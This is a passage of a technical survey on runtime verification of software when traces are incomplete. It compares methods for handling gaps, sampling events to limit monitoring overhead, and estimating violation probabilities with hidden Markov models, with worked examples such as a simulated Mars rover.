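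The loss-tolerant monitor takes little computation to run. In *A Multi-Trace Model for Runtime Enforcement and Verification Under Uncertainty*, Taleb (2024) compares several methods and reports that this monitor has at most two more states than the ordinary monitor and between 5 and 534 more transitions. Taleb gives the algorithm's running time as m × n × 2ⁿ for m event types and n states. Joshi and colleagues tested the method on common LTL patterns and on traces from Google's computing clusters and the media player MPlayer.

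### Gaps in streams of values

A monitor may also have to calculate quantities, such as the average load of a processor over the last five seconds. TeSSLa is a language for such calculations. Its programs use a small set of operators to turn input streams of timestamped events into output streams. In *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019), Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues adapt these operators to streams with gaps. They assume that the monitor receives the exact start and end of each gap.

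In their abstract event streams, there are four possibilities at each moment within the recorded period: an event with a known value, an event whose value is partly or wholly unknown, no event, or a gap. During a gap, any number of events may have occurred. Each operator passes this information on in its own way:

- **Time** replaces the value of each event with its timestamp. Gaps stay as they are.
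- **Lift** applies a function to whatever the input streams contain at the same moment. One such function merges two streams and gives priority to the first. If the first stream has a gap while the second has an event, the output certainly has an event, but its value is unknown. If the second has no event or also has a gap, the output has a gap.
- **Last** takes a stream of values and a stream of triggers, and outputs the most recent earlier value at each trigger. If there has been a gap since the last recorded value, it outputs an event with an unknown value. If the gap is in the triggers, the output has a gap as well, provided that there may have been an earlier value.
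- **Signal lift** combines the previous operators to treat each stream as a signal that keeps its value until the next event. A gap in one input leads to a gap in the output, except where the other input has an event. The output then has an event too, usually with an unknown value, if the first stream had a value before the gap.
- **Delay** produces an event after a calculated waiting time. If a gap may hide the start of the waiting time or a reset, the output has a gap at the moment when the event would be due. An unknown waiting time leads to a gap that lasts until the next reset.

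Suppose a program adds up the values in one stream and starts again from zero whenever a reset arrives in another. It receives 2 and 4, which gives a sum of 6, and then the stream of values has a gap. If the next value after the gap is 3, the program certainly produces a new sum, but that sum could be any number. A reset then returns the sum to zero, and later sums are exact again. Here recovery means that the output no longer depends on anything in the gap.

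Leucker and colleagues prove that each adapted operator is sound, meaning that its output allows for every result the original operator could produce from a completion of the input. A chain of sound operators is also sound, so any event with an exact value in the final output occurs with that value for every completion of the input.

They also prove that each individual operator retains as much information as an abstract stream can hold. Chains of operators can still lose precision. Suppose the reset in the example instead arrives directly after the gap, before any new value. The program compares the time of the last reset with the time of the last value to decide whether to start from zero. The "time" operator turns timestamps into ordinary values, and because of the gap, "last" then outputs a completely unknown value. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, even though any value in the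 gap must have come before the reset. Leucker and colleagues solve this with a combined operator that outputs a range of possible times, from the last recorded value to the end of the gap.

To measure the loss of precision, they compared the output of eight programs with the best possible output, which they found by trying every way of filling the gaps. This was feasible only for short traces with a few momentary gaps. A score of 0 means that the output is fully determined, and higher scores mean more ambiguity. Four programs matched the best possible score. The largest difference was for a program that detects bursts of events, which scored 0.336 when the best possible score was 0.152. Output can still be ambiguous when it matches the best possible score. One of the four programs, which calculates a moving average from a queue of limited size, had the highest score of all, 0.365.

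The adapted programs needed chains of operators 16 to 34 times as long as those in the originals. Leucker and colleagues measured overhead by chain length because running times depend heavily on the software that executes the programs. The increase is typically a constant factor, so a program whose running time was proportional to the length of the trace still runs in proportional time after adaptation.

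### Events that are only partly known

A trace may contain every event but hide some details, for example because the monitor is not allowed to read them. Taleb represents this as a multi-trace, in which each position holds a set of possible events, each assigning true or false to every proposition. An "access proxy" describes how the restrictions turn the original events into these sets. The monitor returns the set of all verdicts that could result from choosing one event at each position.

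A multi-trace can preserve connections between propositions that are lost when each is marked as unknown. For example, the message "Error reading resource" may mean a disk failure or a network failure. If the monitor treats both propositions as unknown, it must also allow for the case where neither failure occurred. A multi-trace can list only the two real possibilities. If the rule is that an alert must immediately follow every failure, the monitor can then report a violation when the next event is not an alert, whichever failure it was.

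The set of verdicts is also more informative than a plain "unknown". The set {unknown, false} means that a violation may already have occurred, while {unknown} rules out any violation that the full trace would reveal by that point. Taleb also calculates the fraction of possible traces that lead to each verdict, which is the verdict's probability only if all the possible traces are equally likely.

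Taleb proves that the method is sound if the proxy outputs one set for each original event and that set always includes the real event. A multi-trace cannot express connections between different positions. For example, if two log entries hide the name of the same patient, the monitor combines every possible name in the first entry with every possible name in the second, including pairs of different people. Its definite verdicts are still correct, but it may miss some that depend on the two names being the same. In Taleb's experiments, the proxy slowed monitoring by a factor of at most eight and increased peak memory use by a factor of less than 1.5.

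### Precision and cost compared

All four approaches are sound if their description of the losses is correct. They differ in how much they let us conclude and in the resources they need.

| Method | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of states | precise if every filling is possible | one lookup per symbol with sets computed in advance; otherwise the work grows with the number of possible states |
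| Resetting events | no verdict after a gap until a resetting event arrives | one lookup per event |
| Abstract TeSSLa streams | each operator is precise, but combinations may not be | typically a constant factor; operator chains 16–34 times as long in tests |
| Multi-traces | precise if the choices at different positions are independent | up to 8 times slower in tests |

For a requirement with a small automaton, sets of states are usually the best choice, because the table of sets stays small and the monitor still reaches every verdict that the record supports. Abstract streams are better for calculations with numbers and times, and they also handle gaps that may contain any number of events. But Taleb points out that they describe the possible values of each variable separately, so they cannot express that exactly one of two failures occurred. A multi-trace can express this if the record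 still has a place for every event.

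## Sampling events to limit monitoring cost

Engineers sample events, deliberately leaving gaps in the trace, because a monitor that processes every event can slow a system down too much. If a program runs for time R on its own and for R + M with a monitor, the monitoring overhead is M/R. For example, a program that takes 100 seconds alone and 110 with a monitor has an overhead of 10%.

Taleb and colleagues attribute this overhead to calling the monitor, evaluating propositions, running the added code that extracts events, and competing for shared resources. Engineers may be able to avoid some of it without sampling. *An In-depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing* (2024) found that 36.74% of monitoring time went to test code and libraries, which engineers may not want to check.

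### Single events, time windows or whole runs

Suppose a violation consists of three particular events, and the monitor keeps each event independently with probability 0.1. It receives all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If it instead keeps whole runs at the same rate, it receives all three with probability 0.1, while processing the same number of events on average. Even if the violation occurs in 50 runs, sampling individual events captures it in full at least once with probability only 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Sampling whole runs does so with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

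Sampling single events also causes false alarms. Suppose a program must close every file it opens, but closes only 1,000 of the 1,010 files it opens. A monitor samples each event with probability 0.1, treats its sample as complete, and raises an alarm whenever it receives "open" but not "close" for a file. For each closed file, the probability of a false alarm is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so on average the monitor raises 90 false alarms and one correct one. If it instead samples 10% of the files, with all their events, it still raises one correct alarm on average and no false ones.

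A monitor can also run only during periodic time windows. If it runs for 10 seconds in every 100, a violation whose events span one second falls entirely within a window with probability (10 − 1)/100 = 0.09. If the events span more than 10 seconds, no window contains them all.

| What the monitor samples | Chance of receiving a whole three-event violation at rate 0.1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
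| Single events | 0.001 | false alarms when the sample omits a response |
| Windows of 10 seconds | 0.09 if it spans 1 second, 0 if it spans more than 10 | the same at the edges of windows |
| Whole objects or runs | 0.1 | one busy object or run can cost a lot |

An object is a suitable sampling unit only if a monitor can check the requirement from that object's events alone. The Java iterator rule in the previous section involves both an iterator and its collection. If a monitor samples the two independently at rate 0.1, it observes both with probability 0.01.

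Marking the gaps prevents the false alarms because the monitor can then report "unknown". Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, note that earlier sampling monitors largely ignored the problem and reported the result for the remaining events. For example, the sampled trace a b c a b c a b c satisfies the requirement that c eventually follows every a, but the program may have produced another a after the last c. Their method, described in the next section, estimates the probability that the requirement holds.

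### Controlling the overhead by feedback

Monitoring overhead varies even at a fixed sampling rate, because programs produce events in bursts. In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues let the user choose a target overhead, and a controller switches monitoring on and off to meet it. The controller works with the share of total running time spent on monitoring, which is o/(1 + o) for an overhead o, so a target of 10% allows a share of about 9.1%.

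Their simpler design, the global controller, tracks the total time spent on monitoring so far. The program contains two copies of each function that it may monitor, one with monitoring code and one without. At each call, the controller selects the copy without monitoring code if monitoring's share of the running time so far is above the target, and the other copy otherwise. This choice is quick, but a function that runs only during busy periods may never be monitored.

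The cascade controller therefore gives each function or block of memory a controller of its own. After an event, this controller switches monitoring off for a delay of

d = p/m − (τ + p),

where p is the time taken to process the event, τ is the time for which monitoring was on before the event arrived, and m is the target share for this source. If p is 1 microsecond, τ is 4 and m is 0.1, the delay is 5 microseconds, so that processing takes 1 microsecond out of 10. A source with few events needs no delay, and the monitor receives all of them. A central controller periodically adjusts m for all sources, so that busy ones can use time that quiet ones leave over.

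Huang and colleagues tested both designs with a tool that records the smallest and largest value of each integer variable. On the compression program bzip2, the global controller kept overhead close to the target for targets from 10% to 140%. With a target of zero, the controller and the unused monitoring code still added 4% overhead. The search program grep spends most of its time waiting for the disk, so monitoring 99.7% of its events added only 9% overhead.

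With a 10% target, the two controllers were about equally accurate overall on bzip2, but the global controller did better for variables with more than a million updates and the cascade controller did better for those with fewer than 100. For the three variables with 10 to 100 updates, the global controller never observed more than one update each, which gave no information about their range.

Ranges tolerate sampling well because successive values of a variable are often close together. Detecting memory that a program has stopped using is harder, since a missed access makes the memory look idle. Huang and colleagues solve this by pausing monitoring of a block of memory only after detecting an access to it. Their tool protects the block so that the next access triggers a hardware interrupt. After the interrupt, it removes the protection for the calculated delay and then restores it. If the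 block stays protected for longer than a set limit without an interrupt, the tool reports it as idle. Monitoring was on for that entire period, so sampling cannot have caused the tool to miss an access. The tool's lowest overhead on bzip2 was 1.1%.

### Following whole objects

*QVM* (Arnold, Vechev and Yahav, 2008) samples whole objects in a modified version of IBM's Java virtual machine. When a program creates an object, QVM decides whether to track it and, if so, sets a bit in the object's header. The monitor then receives every relevant call on tracked objects and none on the others. It can therefore check whether the program closes a file without mistaking an unsampled call for a missing one.

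QVM adjusts the sampling rate separately for each allocation site, a place in the code that creates objects. It lowers the rate at sites where tracking adds a lot of overhead and can continue to track every object from rarely executed sites. With an overhead budget of 5%, this covered nearly all allocation sites in the benchmarks, whereas a single rate for the whole program missed a significant share of sites in at least half of the benchmarks.

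Tracking one long-lived object can alone exceed the budget if the object receives very many calls. QVM then stops tracking it partway through, which leaves its record incomplete. The monitor may have to discard that object, so the most heavily used objects may go unchecked.

Without sampling, the requirements chosen for the benchmarks slowed some programs down about tenfold. QVM generally kept close to budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%, and its cost with sampling switched off was at most 2.5%. The share of objects it could track varied greatly between programs:

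| Program | Budget 1% | Budget 10% | Budget 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| javac | 0.4% of objects | 9% | 49% |
| eclipse | 4% | 28% | 67% |
| jess | 63% | 87% | 100% |

Full tracking of javac had an overhead of about 970%. Tracking half the objects took roughly a tenth of that overhead, because a small number of objects caused most of it. Arnold and colleagues also used QVM in their daily work. In 13 applications, it found 82 places in the code that created objects the program later failed to release.

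### Head and tail sampling

Systems that trace requests through many online services also sample whole units, keeping or dropping all the events of a request together. In head sampling, the system decides whether to record a request when it arrives and passes that decision to every service involved. The detection rate equals the sampling rate for any kind of violation, and services do not have to record the unsampled requests.

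Tail sampling waits until a request finishes before deciding whether to keep it, so it can keep, for example, every request that failed or took unusually long. This finds more of the violations that come with failures or delays. A transfer that skipped its approval but otherwise ran normally shows neither, so the system keeps it only at the rate for ordinary requests. Running the monitor before the sampling decision avoids this, because the system can then use the verdict to decide what to keep. But tail sampling reduces only storage and later analysis, since the services must first record everything.

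Keeping all failed requests but only some of the others distorts the measured frequency of violations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests fail, and the system keeps all of these and 1% of the others. If 60 failed requests and 200 others violate a requirement, the sample will contain about 199 requests with 62 violations, a rate of 31%, while the true rate is 2.6%. An analyst can correct for this by counting each sampled request that did not fail 100 times.

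### Reading the state at fixed intervals

In systems with strict deadlines, such as engine controllers, a burst of calls to the monitor can be worse than a higher but steady overhead. Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister, in *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, therefore have the monitor read the program's variables at regular intervals. They calculate the longest interval at which it cannot miss a relevant change:

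1. Identify every instruction that can change a variable in the requirement.
2. Draw a graph of the possible paths through the program and label each step with its shortest possible execution time.
3. Remove all other instructions from the graph, adding up the times along each path and keeping the shortest path where there are several.
4. Take the shortest time that remains between one relevant instruction and the next.

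At most one change can occur between two readings at this interval. If the program runs more slowly than the calculation assumes, the monitor reads some states more than once. This repetition is the stutter described earlier, and it cannot change the verdict on a requirement that doesn't use the operator X ("next"). Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that for such requirements the sampled states give the same verdict as the full trace, provided the monitor finishes each reading and evaluation before the next reading is due.

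The safe interval can be very short. If two consecutive instructions change relevant variables and each takes one unit of time, the monitor must read the state at every unit. To lengthen the interval, the program can save some changes in a buffer, which the monitor reads along with the current state. For three changes separated by 1 and 4 units, saving the middle one raises the interval from 1 to 5 units. Choosing the fewest changes to save for a given interval is NP-complete, but a standard solver took 56 seconds on average for the test programs.

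In tests on a small embedded processor, periodic reading without a buffer was slower than calling the monitor at each change, and the program minver took 1.33 times as long. A buffer allowed intervals 50 or 100 times as long, and three programs then ran faster than with a monitor called at each change. For the program lms, a 5,088-bit buffer reduced the running time by 57%. However, many of the changes were inside loops, and Bonakdarpour and colleagues used trial runs to estimate how many times each loop would repeat. A loop that repeats more times than estimated could overfill the buffer.

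### When the order between snapshots is unknown

A periodic record can include all changes but leave their order uncertain. For example, a proposed "black box" for medical devices stores the changes from each period in one snapshot. In *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, Wang, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) check such records against past-time LTL, whose operators refer to earlier steps. "Once φ", for instance, means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step.

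In one of their snapshots, x changes from 2 to 3, while y changes from 4 to 3, then to 2 and back to 4. The order of y's changes is known, but x may have changed before, between or after them. That leaves four possible sequences of values (x, y):

- (2,4), (3,4), (3,3), (3,2), (3,4)
- (2,4), (2,3), (3,3), (3,2), (3,4)
- (2,4), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2), (3,4)
- (2,4), (2,3), (2,2), (2,4), (3,4)

If the trace begins here, "once x = y" is true, because x equals y at some point in every sequence. "Once x > y" is unknown, because it holds in the first three sequences but not in the fourth. Every sequence ends with the same values of x and y, so the unknown order cannot affect a requirement that refers only to those final values.

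The algorithm goes through every possible order within a snapshot, but carries only one value (true, false or unknown) for each part of the formula to the next snapshot. This keeps the number of orders from multiplying across snapshots, but makes the method imprecise for the same reason as the piecewise evaluation described earlier.

Wang and colleagues tested 625 randomly generated formulas on 40 random traces of 20 snapshots each. The final verdict was unknown in 15.61% of the 25,000 combinations. When a verdict was unknown at any point in a trace, the final verdict was also unknown in 51.34% of cases. Because the formulas and values were random, these rates are a poor guide to how often unknown verdicts would occur with a real device.

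### Sampling for data races

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory without synchronization and at least one of them writes to it. A detector that samples each access independently at 3% has only a 0.09% probability of capturing both accesses in a race. To do better, it must look for the second access whenever it has sampled the first.

*PACER* (Bond, Coons and McKinley, 2010) guarantees that races are detected in proportion to the sampling rate, without false reports. At a 3% rate, the chance of finding a given race is about 3%, so it is useful to run the detector on many copies of a program. The paper reports that detectors that check every access slow programs down by a factor of eight or more. Pacer can also have high overhead, which *ProRace* (2017) cites as 86% at the 3% rate.

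*Efficient Timestamping for Sampling-based Race Detection* (2025) treats choosing a sample and finding the races that involve it as separate problems. Even when the sample is small, finding those races may require work at every event in the trace. *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples* (Al Thokair, Zhang and Mathur, 2025) avoids this with a randomized detector that processes a constant number of events, regardless of the trace's length. The detector never reports a false race, and it finds a race with high probability if many of the trace's events would have to change to remove all the races. This detection guarantee does not cover a long trace with one isolated race, because changing a few events may be enough to remove it. The detector is therefore suited to finding programs with widespread synchronization errors, but not to certifying that a particular run had no races.

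### Letting the requirement guide the sampling

A monitor can also use the requirement to decide what to observe next. *Active Monitoring with RTLola: A Specification-Guided Scheduling Approach* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer, RV25 conference, 2025) presents a method of this kind with RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data such as sensor readings.

Such guidance can reduce monitoring overhead without affecting verdicts. For example, suppose a small automaton monitors the rule that b must immediately follow every a. When no b is due, the monitor only needs to receive the next a. Any b or c before then leaves its state unchanged, so the system need not report it. After an a, the monitor needs the next event, whatever it is. After a violation, it needs no further events.

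## Estimating the probability of a violation with hidden Markov models

When the events missing from a gap could change the verdict, the methods described so far return "unknown", whether a violation in the gap is almost certain or very unlikely. A monitor with a statistical model of the system can calculate how likely each way of filling the gap is, and from that the probability of a violation. Most work of this kind uses hidden Markov models, which a program can learn from recorded traces.

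### The model and the forward algorithm

A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between a fixed number of states. At each step the system produces one event, which the monitor can observe, and then moves to its next state, which the monitor cannot observe. Three sets of numbers define the model:

- π(i) is the probability that the system starts in state i.
- A(i, j) is the probability that it moves from state i to state j.
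- b(j, v) is the probability that it produces event v in state j.

The next state depends only on the current state, and the event depends only on the state that produces it. Because of this, a monitor can process a trace one event at a time with the forward algorithm. Let αₜ(j) be the probability that the system produces the first t events, o₁ to oₜ, and is in state j at step t. Then

α₁(j) = π(j) · b(j, o₁)

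αₜ₊₁(j) = [Σᵢ αₜ(i) · A(i, j)] · b(j, oₜ₊₁)

Dividing each αₜ(j) by the sum over j gives the belief state, which is the probability of each state given the events so far.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) uses the example of a car whose sensor reports "dry" on a dry road and "icy" both on ice and off the road. From a dry stretch, the car moves onto ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with 0.1. From ice, it moves to a dry stretch with probability 0.5, stays on ice with 0.25 and leaves the road with 0.25. Once off the road, it stays there.

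Suppose the readings are dry, icy, icy. After the second reading, α is 0.9 for ice and 0.1 for off the road. After the third, it is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for ice and 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325 for off the road. The sum, 0.55, is the probability of getting these three readings. The car is therefore off the road with probability 0.325/0.55, or about 59%.

### Pairing the model with the monitor

A requirement may depend on events long past, so estimating the system's current state is not enough to tell how likely a violation is. The monitor's automaton keeps track of that history, and the solution is to estimate its state together with the system's. *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems* (Wilcox, 2010) does this for requirements about hidden physical states, such as those of a car's lane-keeping system. Stoller and colleagues do it for requirements about events and extend the method to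 traces with gaps.

Their example is a Mars rover that must carry out every command successfully, without reporting a failure first. The monitor has three states: no command pending, command pending, and violated. The hidden Markov model also has three states. In s1 the system always produces a command, and in s2 it always produces a dispatch, which records that the command has reached an instrument. In s3 it produces a success with probability 0.97 and a failure with probability 0.03.

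Let αₜ(i, m) be the probability that the system produces the first t events and that the model is then in state i and the monitor in state m. As before, δ(m, v) is the monitor state that follows m when event v arrives. For a recorded event o, the new value is

αₜ₊₁(j, n) = Σ αₜ(i, m) · A(i, j) · b(j, o),

where the sum runs over all model states i and all monitor states m with δ(m, o) = n. The probability that the requirement holds is the sum of α over all pairs with an accepting monitor state, divided by the sum over all pairs.

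### Adding up what a gap may hide

In a gap, the monitor has no event to process, so the algorithm considers every event that the model could have produced. Let p(j; m, n) be the probability that an event produced in model state j takes the monitor from m to n. It is the sum of b(j, v) over all events v with δ(m, v) = n. The effect of a gap of k events then follows step by step:

g₀(i, m; j, n) = 1 if i = j and m = n, and 0 otherwise

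gₖ₊₁(i, m; j, n) = Σ gₖ(i, m; i′, m′) · A(i′, j) · p(j; m′, n),

with the sum over all intermediate pairs (i′, m′). If L(k) is the probability that the gap contains k events, the update for the whole gap is

αₜ₊₁(j, n) = Σₖ L(k) · Σ αₜ(i, m) · gₖ(i, m; j, n),

where the inner sum runs over all pairs (i, m). If the program counts the events it skips, L gives probability 1 to a single length.

Suppose the rover's record for one command is "command, dispatch, gap", and the gap hides exactly one event. Before the gap, the model is certainly in s2 and the command is pending. From s2, the model moves to s3 with probability 0.93, or with probability 0.07 to a state that produces neither a success nor a failure.

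| Unseen event | Probability | Monitor state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.902 | no command pending |
| Failure | 0.93 × 0.03 ≈ 0.028 | violated |
| Neither | 0.07 | command pending |

If the run ends here, the requirement holds with probability 90.2%. Stoller and colleagues count a command still pending at the end as a violation, because the rover can lose commands without reporting a failure. The command is still pending with probability 7%, and in that case it may still succeed if the run continues.

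This example also shows why the algorithm must track pairs. Separate estimates would give a probability of 0.93 for s3 and 0.07 for "command pending". Multiplying them gives a probability of 0.065 that both hold, but the true probability is 0 because either event in s3 settles the command.

Now suppose the gap is empty with probability 0.2 and hides one event with probability 0.8. The probability of success falls to 0.8 × 0.902 ≈ 0.722, the probability of failure falls to 0.022, and the probability that the command is still pending rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.256.

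The same formula can also handle silent loss, where lost events leave no mark in the trace. The analyst inserts a gap symbol at the start of the trace and after every event, with a distribution L that gives most of the probability to length zero. However, the published formula for a gap at the start advances the model before it produces its first event, so in the rover model a lost first command would count as a lost dispatch. Adding a start state that produces no event avoids this.

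### The rover experiment

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on 200 traces from a simulated rover mission, each with 200 commands and 587 events on average. About half the traces met the requirement. In the others, roughly 30% of the commands failed or disappeared. A simulated overhead controller replaced 47% of the events with single-event gaps. They used half of the traces to learn a six-state model and the other half to test it.

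To measure accuracy, they grouped the test traces by estimated probability and compared the average estimate in each group with the share of traces that met the requirement. The average difference was 0.0205, compared with 0.3135 when they ignored the gaps and checked the remaining events as if nothing were missing.

The low calibration error means that about 70% of the traces with an estimate near 0.7, for example, met the requirement. It does not measure how well the method separates traces that met the requirement from those that violated it. A method that gave every trace the same estimate, equal to the overall share of traces that met the requirement, would also have a calibration error near zero.

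The conditions were also favourable to the monitor. The training and test traces came from the same simulator, because export restrictions kept the real rover software out of the study. The experimenters gave the monitor the length of every gap and the command it belonged to, which they looked up in the original trace. A real monitor checks each command separately and usually cannot tell which command a missing event concerned.

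### Making the estimates faster

The calculation for a gap can take far longer than monitoring an event, which defeats the purpose of sampling. In *Adaptive Runtime Verification* (2012), Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues therefore do the calculation in advance. Their program builds a graph in which each node is a probability distribution over pairs of states, and each edge leads to the distribution that follows a particular event or gap. While the system runs, the monitor only follows edges.

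The number of possible distributions may be infinite, so the program reuses an existing node if its probabilities differ from the new ones by at most ε in total. Bartocci and colleagues argue that each such approximation adds at most ε to the error. Even if they are right, the bound is uninformative after 20 approximations with ε = 0.1, the value in their experiments, because two distributions can never differ by more than 2 in total.

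The argument also fails when the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, as theirs does. Suppose the system is certainly in state A, but the reused node gives state B a probability of 5%. If the next event is 1,000 times as likely in B as in A, the rescaled estimate for B rises to about 98%, although the correct value is still zero.

Bartocci and colleagues also use the estimates to decide what to monitor. For each object, the program calculates the expected number of steps to a violation. Hardware debugging registers then report every access to the most critical object in each thread, even when ordinary monitoring is off. The researchers tested this on a rule in the Linux file system Btrfs that a thread must hold a lock when it accesses certain data. They counted an estimated violation probability above 0.8 as an alarm. The detection rates below are for an error they inserted,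 and the false alarm counts are averages per run of the correct code.

| Share of function calls monitored | No extra supervision | Random object supervised | Most critical object supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% detected, 30.3 false alarms | 57.4%, 11.7 | 50.1%, 12 |
| 75% | 31.2%, 47 | 69.3%, 36 | 79.4%, 17 |
| 85% | 34.1%, 5,502 | 72.3%, 5,606 | 85.1%, 5,449 |

Choosing the most critical object helped at the two higher sampling rates but was worse than a random choice at 50%. The jump to about 5,500 false alarms at 85% is more worrying, because a monitor that receives more events should make fewer mistakes. The researchers had not yet found the cause.

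The graph also takes a lot of memory. *Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering* (Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues) replaces the exact calculation with random simulation. Each "particle" is one guess at the current pair of states. After a recorded event, the algorithm moves each particle to a new state and gives more weight to the particles that made the event likely. From time to time, it draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights. In a gap, it simulates the missing events for each particle. After the gap, it can "peek" at part of the program's state, for example to check whether a thread holds a lock, and discard particles that are inconsistent with what it finds.

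For a model with five states, 150 particles took 3,380 bytes, the precomputed graph 361,240 and the exact algorithm 480. The precomputed graph was always the fastest. In the accuracy tests, the researchers chose the number of particles so that particle filtering ran about twice as fast as the exact algorithm. The figures below are total errors over 100 points of a trace in which a gap followed every recorded event.

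| Setting | Exact | Precomputed | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of one event | 19.97 | 22.53 | 17.61 |
| Gaps of two events | 27.13 | 24.44 | 18.28 |
| Gaps of two events, with peeking | 10.65 | 10.24 | 8.23 |

Peeking clearly helps. The advantage of particles over the exact algorithm is misleading, however, because the exact algorithm used the model that generated the traces, so its probabilities were correct. The error at each point is the distance between the estimate and the true value, 0 or 1, so an overconfident estimate can have a lower average error than a correct one. If a state has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.3.

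The published algorithm is also overconfident in gaps because it counts the probability of each missing event twice. It draws the event according to its probability and then multiplies the particle's weight by that same probability. In the rover example, this would lower the estimated probability of a failure from 2.8% to about 0.1%, which is a serious error for a monitor meant to detect rare violations.

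### Richer models of the system

A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states, so it cannot represent a protocol in which, say, every "push" needs a matching "pop" at any depth. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes such protocols with recursive expressions and assigns probabilities to the events possible at each point. It proves that for a protocol translated from a hidden Markov model, one version of its method gives the same values as the forward algorithm.

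The other version by Ancona and colleagues allows for violations. In one example, a lost message was A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3, and the next recorded message is allowed only after A. The forward algorithm would raise the probability of A to 1. Ancona and colleagues keep it at 0.7, because the system may have sent B and then broken the protocol. Their method needs one gap symbol for each missing event, and the number of possibilities can grow quickly with each gap. They provide a prototype but no measurements.

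Sometimes nobody can put a probability on what happens next. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. A camera reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but the driver's decisions have no known probabilities. A Markov decision process can represent both, since it combines random steps with open choices. The monitor assumes the worst choices that fit the model:

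risk of a trace = max over all choices of Σₛ P(s | trace, choices) · r(s)

Here r(s) is the risk in state s, for example the probability of a collision within a given number of steps.

The forward algorithm now has to track many distributions, because different choices lead to different beliefs. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states that require 2ⁿ distributions. Discarding some of them is unsafe, since later observations may make any of them the most dangerous. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. In one of their examples, the next observation is possible only from the state that the rounding removed, so the monitor would assign the real trace probability zero.

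Their alternative makes a copy of the model for each step of the trace. Whenever a simulated run produces an observation that differs from the record, the run restarts from the beginning, so only runs that match the record reach the end. A standard optimization method can then find the highest-risk choices in polynomial time, although memory use grows with the length of the trace.

The experiments compared both methods on 50 traces per model, with a limit of one second per observation. On a landing model with 41,820 states, the forward method exceeded the limit on every trace within 100 observations. The alternative completed all 50 traces of 500 observations with a fast approximate solver, but only 11 with an exact one. On one robot navigation model, the forward method completed all 50 traces, while the alternative completed 43 and 45 with the two solvers. Which method is better depends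 on how strongly the open choices affect the belief.

### When the monitor or the model is wrong

A small device may not have the computing power to calculate probabilities. Van der Maas and Junges therefore turn a hidden Markov model into an ordinary finite automaton that raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold. In the car example, with a threshold of 25% and traces of up to three readings, an automaton that raises an alarm after two consecutive "icy" readings is correct on every trace.

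Their program learns the automaton by querying the risk of individual traces. It then searches for a trace on which the automaton is wrong and uses any such trace to correct it. The search covers every trace up to a chosen length, about 10²² traces in some tests. The problem is coNP-complete, and some checks took more than an hour. When random sampling replaced the search, the learned automata still missed alarms on 6 of 38 benchmarks, even with up to 100,000 samples per test. *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (Junges, Seshia and Torfah, 2025) applies a similar learning scheme to Markov decision processes.

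This proves that the automaton agrees with the model, but the model itself may be wrong. A model learned only from correct runs, for instance, may assign a probability close to zero to a violation in a gap. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) address errors in the transition probabilities by learning a range for each one. The monitor reports the highest risk under any model within these ranges. If the true model is among them, the reported risk is never lower than the risk under the true model.

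Each range starts out wide and narrows as data arrive. Suppose a state has occurred N times and a particular state followed it k times. The program replaces each end of the range, I, with

(n · I + k) / (n + N),

where n determines how much weight the old range keeps. With n = 10 and a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99, 9 transitions in 10 visits give a range of about 0.46 to 0.95, and 93 in 100 visits give 0.85 to 0.94. If new data conflict with the old range, the program uses a smaller n. It also collects more runs around traces for which the highest and lowest possible risks are still far apart.

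In a robot navigation benchmark, ordinary hidden Markov models underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, while the interval models almost always overestimated it. The interval models therefore raised more false alarms, at a rate of 21.4% averaged over all alarm thresholds, compared with 17.0% for a monitor with the true model. On another benchmark, an interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, while an ordinary one took 1.8.

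Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but with finite data the ranges may not contain the true values. The proof also assumes that the set of states is correct. When they withheld some system variables in a benchmark based on snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk of some traces. On the larger of the two aircraft models they could evaluate, all the learned monitors gave estimates far from the correct risk, and learning for an even larger model did not finish within 12 hours.

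### When loss depends on behaviour

The estimate can also be wrong when the transition probabilities are right, because Stoller and colleagues use the same distribution of gap lengths whatever state the system is in. Their method therefore doesn't treat a gap as evidence of what happened during it. This is reasonable if the monitor decides what to record by coin flip, doubtful if an overhead controller switches monitoring off during busy periods, and wrong if the fault that causes a violation also crashes the logger.

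Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs violate a requirement. Records are lost for 50% of the violating runs and 5% of the others, so 50 + 45 = 95 are missing. A run with a missing record therefore has a 53% chance of being a violation. Of the 905 surviving records, 50 show a violation, or 5.5%. An analyst who assumes that loss is random would estimate the overall violation rate at 5.5%, when it is 10%. A model learned from the surviving records would have the same bias.

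The analyst cannot detect this mistake from the surviving records. They contain 50 violations, 855 correct runs and 95 runs whose outcome is unknown, so the total number of violations could be anywhere from 50 to 145. Without further information, the analyst can conclude only that the violation rate is between 5% and 14.5%.

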